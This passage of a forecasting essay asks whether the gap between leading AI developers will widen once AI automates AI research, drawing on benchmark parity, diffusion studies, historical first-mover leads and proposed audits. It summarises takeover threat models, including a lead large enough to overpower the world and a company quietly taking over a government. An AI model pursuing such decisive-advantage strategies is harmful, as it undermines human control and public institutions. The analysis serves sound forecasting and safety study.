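How much present closeness should change a forecast also depends on how closeness is measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts four companies within 25 Elo points of one another in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic was first with 1,503 and OpenAI fourth with 1,481, so by the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. But someone who asks for a recipe or a short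 program can't tell which model would be better at running a research project. Arena scores would probably be close on any of the three theories, so they should hardly move a forecast.

### What should carry over

Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162* (April 2026) argued that the level of parity between models requires explanation. The explanation matters more for a forecast than the parity itself, because only some of the things that could keep developers close would outlast the automation of AI research.

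The calculation above already includes this indirect evidence, which is the main reason closeness today gets a slightly lower probability under the late-gap theory than under the small-gap theory. For example, if methods spread slowly between developers, closeness today is less likely and a large gap after automation is more likely.

The effect of present closeness on the forecast shrinks at each step of the reasoning. Suppose a forecaster thinks methods are equally likely to spread fast or slowly today, and that developers have a 90% chance of being close if methods spread fast and a 60% chance if they spread slowly. Seeing that developers are close raises the chance that methods spread fast from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that copying has a 50% chance of keeping pace with automated research if methods spread fast today and a 20% chance if they don't. The chance that copying keeps pace then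 rises from 35% to 38%. If a large gap has a 30% chance when copying keeps pace and a 60% chance otherwise, its overall chance falls from 49.5% to 48.6%, a drop of about one percentage point.

How fast methods spread today depends largely on people and released products. Automating research won't make people talk to former colleagues any sooner, so only part of today's speed should carry over. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew the details of a new product or process within about a year.

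Rediscovery should carry over much better, because a rival's own AI can do it. After an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, someone at Anthropic tried the problem on Mythos. According to *AI #170*, Mythos could solve it too, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one. Mythos had an advantage, since people already knew that AI could solve the problem. Scientific American reported that two teams submitted papers on the same day proving the same result in quantum cryptography, and both credited the core ideas to OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. An idea probably won't stay exclusive for long if rivals have equally good models, but a follower whose model is much weaker than the leader's private one might not find it at all.

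Closeness is weak evidence that compute is equal, since Chinese developers are close with far fewer chips. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that research progress has recently sped up must raise their estimate of at least one step in producing that progress, so crediting one step less means crediting another more. Similarly, a forecaster who attributes less of the Chinese developers' closeness to copying must attribute more of it to efficient methods or talent.

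Similar trade-offs may explain why the American companies are so close. The forecasting company FutureSearch ranked five of them and put Anthropic last for data and compute, but first for talent and automating research. Google was first for data and compute and third for the other two. FutureSearch still picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026, because it expected having the best feedback loop between AI and AI research to be decisive.

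Two companies may be level today because one has better human researchers and the other has different strengths that make up for it. Full automation would remove most of the advantage of having better researchers, so the two companies may not stay level.

Closeness also suggests that AI progress has been fairly smooth, with no secret insight that put its finder years ahead. This should carry over best, since it is probably a fact about the research problems and not about the people working on them. But smooth progress only rules out sudden jumps. Suppose people add a constant amount h to a developer's capability A each year, while AI adds an amount proportional to A:

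dA/dt = h + bA.

Starting from A = 0, capability grows almost linearly, then gradually shifts to exponential growth without a jump. The capability gap between two developers three months apart on this curve would stay nearly constant for a while, then grow exponentially. A smooth record of progress is therefore good evidence against an early leap, but almost no evidence against the gap widening later.

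### Whether the forecast can fail

Someone who answers every year of close competition with "wait until research is automated" can never be shown to be wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's claim that superintelligent AI would have alien motives. They write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent systems.

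One commenter on the essay replied that logical arguments are still evidence when the behaviour can't appear until systems are very capable. There is such an argument for a late gap, since a fixed time lag produces a larger gap when growth is faster. But only observation can show whether research will keep accelerating and whether copying will fail to keep up.

Forecasters can update before full automation, because automation arrives gradually and a late gap should begin to open gradually too. If AI tripled the pace of research at two developers and the time lag between them stayed the same, the gap measured in months of progress at the old pace should triple. If the pace tripled and that gap didn't grow, a forecaster who now gives the late-gap theory a 37% probability should lower it to about 16%, assuming that result had a 30% chance under the late-gap theory and a 90% chance under the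 small-gap theory.

For this to work, the forecaster has to write down in advance what degree of automation counts and how large a gap they expect. "Full automation" is a poor trigger because people may keep doing some small part of the work for years, and someone who expects a large gap could always cite that as the reason none has appeared. Those who expect gaps to stay small should make the same commitment, since years of closeness under human-led research have hardly tested their forecast either.

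A theory that fits the present this easily gets very little support from it. Anyone who still puts the late gap at 37% is basing that number almost entirely on argument.

### Failed forecasts and their authors

*On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* collects forecasts by Yudkowsky that its author considers wrong or overconfident. In 2008, Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with some deep insights and little computing power writes an AI that can reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. In 2001, he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably by about 2008 or 2010. The AI of 2026 instead came from large companies using huge amounts of compute and data, both of which Hanson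 had told him he was underrating.

By its own account, the essay picks bad forecasts on purpose, so nobody can work out a success rate from it. It concludes only that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

That seems right for estimates given without an argument. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a large gap at 30%, an expert puts it at 70%, and the reader weights the two equally, which gives 50%. If the expert's record persuades the reader to cut the expert's weight to a quarter, the estimate falls to 40%. But a reader can check an argument directly. The formula connecting lags, growth rates and gaps, for example, is correct regardless of who derived it.

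The brain in the basement was a forecast of an early leap, so its failure counts mainly against early leaps. It also counts somewhat against forecasts of a late gap, because both assume that AI which improves AI will overcome the usual limits on progress. Someone who overestimated that feedback once may be overestimating it again.

Kokotajlo's record is mixed. In 2019 he imagined that, early in the transition, the leading AI companies would get huge investments or be taken over by governments, then "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries. He thought a one-year lead over the second-best project was normal in technology. The investment has arrived, and companies now hold back some models and many details of how they work. But they have hardly gone quiet, because they sell AI to huge numbers of people, and no one has led the public rankings for a year since GPT-4. Kokotajlo also found the main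 mistake in his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he notes that commenters had attacked the faulty step many times without, as far as he could tell, noticing what was wrong with it. Finding the mistake himself is a reason to trust his later forecasts somewhat more than his first.

Sceptics need the same treatment. Hanson was right about compute and data and wrong, so far, about AI dividing into many separate specialities.

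### Closeness by selection

Analysts compare the leading developers, which are chosen for being near the front, but other developers are far behind. FutureSearch reports that in October 2026 the best models from Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five entries scored between 54 and 58.

Developers can look close simply because only the best ones are being compared. Imagine 20 developers whose abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best is about five points ahead of the second, nine or ten ahead of the fourth, and 37 ahead of the worst. An analyst who looked only at the top four would see small gaps and might wrongly conclude that methods spread quickly or that talent was evenly distributed.

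But if one developer were years ahead, a comparison that left out weaker developers would still show the gap, unless the leader kept its best model secret. The selection objection therefore weakens the indirect evidence about diffusion and talent much more than it weakens the evidence against an early leap.

Each company near the front is also there partly because it could pay for an enormous number of chips. If automation raises the price of keeping up, some of them will drop out, and a 2028 list of the leaders might show gaps as small as today's but include only two companies.

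### How common long leads have been

Past technologies offer a check on these forecasts, but the result depends heavily on which technologies count as similar. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of later competitors for 46 major new products. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. The paper attributes most of this decline to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms.

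Multi-year leads were therefore normal for new products even in the 1980s. A competitor that enters a market may still be well behind, so real parity could have taken longer. But if the trend toward easier movement of knowledge has continued since 1986, the typical interval before a competitor enters is now shorter than 3.4 years.

Estimates of how fast knowledge spreads differ by a factor of almost five. In Mansfield's study, rivals learned the details of a firm's new product or process within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traces ideas through citations and finds that science takes 3.3 years to spread between firms and technology takes 4.8 years. The two methods are probably timing different events, because a rival can learn how a product works long before anyone writes a paper or patent that cites the original.

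Statistics about market pioneers may overstate how long early leads last, because dominant firms may be especially likely to call themselves pioneers. *Pioneer Advantage* points out that 52% of the firms in one widely used dataset describe themselves as pioneers, including several competitors in the same product category. A long lead can also mean that nobody else thought the goal worth the expense. For example, the United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so.

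If research ran at ten times its present pace, the forecast would depend on which comparison we used. A three-month lead, typical of recent AI, would equal two and a half years of progress at the present pace. Mansfield's one-year figure would equal ten years, Agarwal and Gort's interval 34, and the slowest citation lag 48. Kokotajlo thought a lead equal to 30 years of progress would be enough to overpower the world.

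The AI companies' own record is the best guide to the lead one of them will have when automated research begins, because it covers the same firms, many of the same people and the same suppliers. But that record is only a few years long, and people led the research throughout. Older cases are more numerous but don't involve automated research either, so there is no base rate for how a lead changes once research speeds up.

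Kokotajlo responded to a historical objection of this sort, that if hoarding technology could win the world, some country would have done it during the Industrial Revolution. He recalls that England tried, passing laws to keep its inventions at home, but that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. He argues that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does, and that the project would have to keep its secrets for only a few years or months.

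Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagree about whether to compare AI developers with companies or with countries. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up, but he didn't think the same of a company. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that takes over the US government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and perhaps underhanded tactics. On that view, the history of wars between states gives the wrong base rate.

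### Observations that would tell the theories apart

More months of close public scores would add little to a forecast. Four other measurements would be more informative, and all of them could start now.

The lag between *unreleased models* is the most direct measure. If it shrinks as fast as research speeds up, gaps are staying small, but if it stays the same length, a late gap is already opening. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This suggests the companies are close, since both had private models that could do something very difficult at around the same time. But "recent months" could mean a lag of anywhere from days to a whole season, and the companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the two discoveries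 were equally hard.

Announcements are an unreliable guide to how close companies' internal models are, because companies choose what to announce. In the spring, an internal OpenAI model solved three more of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, while Anthropic, according to *AI #162*, had so far chosen not to show what its unreleased models could do. An independent tester would learn much more by giving every company's best internal model the same secret problems on the same day.

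Differences in *growth rates* take longer to detect. A difference between rivals that lasted a year or more would favour a late gap, while one that disappeared once the slower company adopted the same methods would favour small gaps. Suppose one company gained 28 ECI points a year and another 14, so that their scores separated by a little over a point a month. If each model's score has a 90% interval ten points wide and the errors are independent, the scores would have to differ by about seven points before the difference could be distinguished from measurement error, which would take six months.

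Impressions of who is ahead form faster than that and can mislead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. By September, OpenAI was ahead on the public ECI.

Another useful figure is how long rivals take to work out an unpublished method. DeepSeek matched several results of OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months. If research becomes ten times as fast and rivals need only 12 days to work out the next such method, gaps should stay about as small as they are now. If rivals still need four months, the leader will have had the method for the equivalent of more than three years at today's pace. Only the leader knows when it began using a method, so an auditor would have to see the internal records of at least two companies. Companies would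 agree to this more easily if the audit covered methods that everyone already uses, which it could.

The last is *research compute*. A large gap becomes more likely if one developer's share of the chips used for research keeps growing, and less likely if the shares even out. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to track this, along with the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. A company whose capital share rose early would probably be automating early. They think outsiders could begin with public estimates of compute and headcount, and they want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals would show how far automation had gone, but a government would need each company's figures to tell whether one was pulling away.
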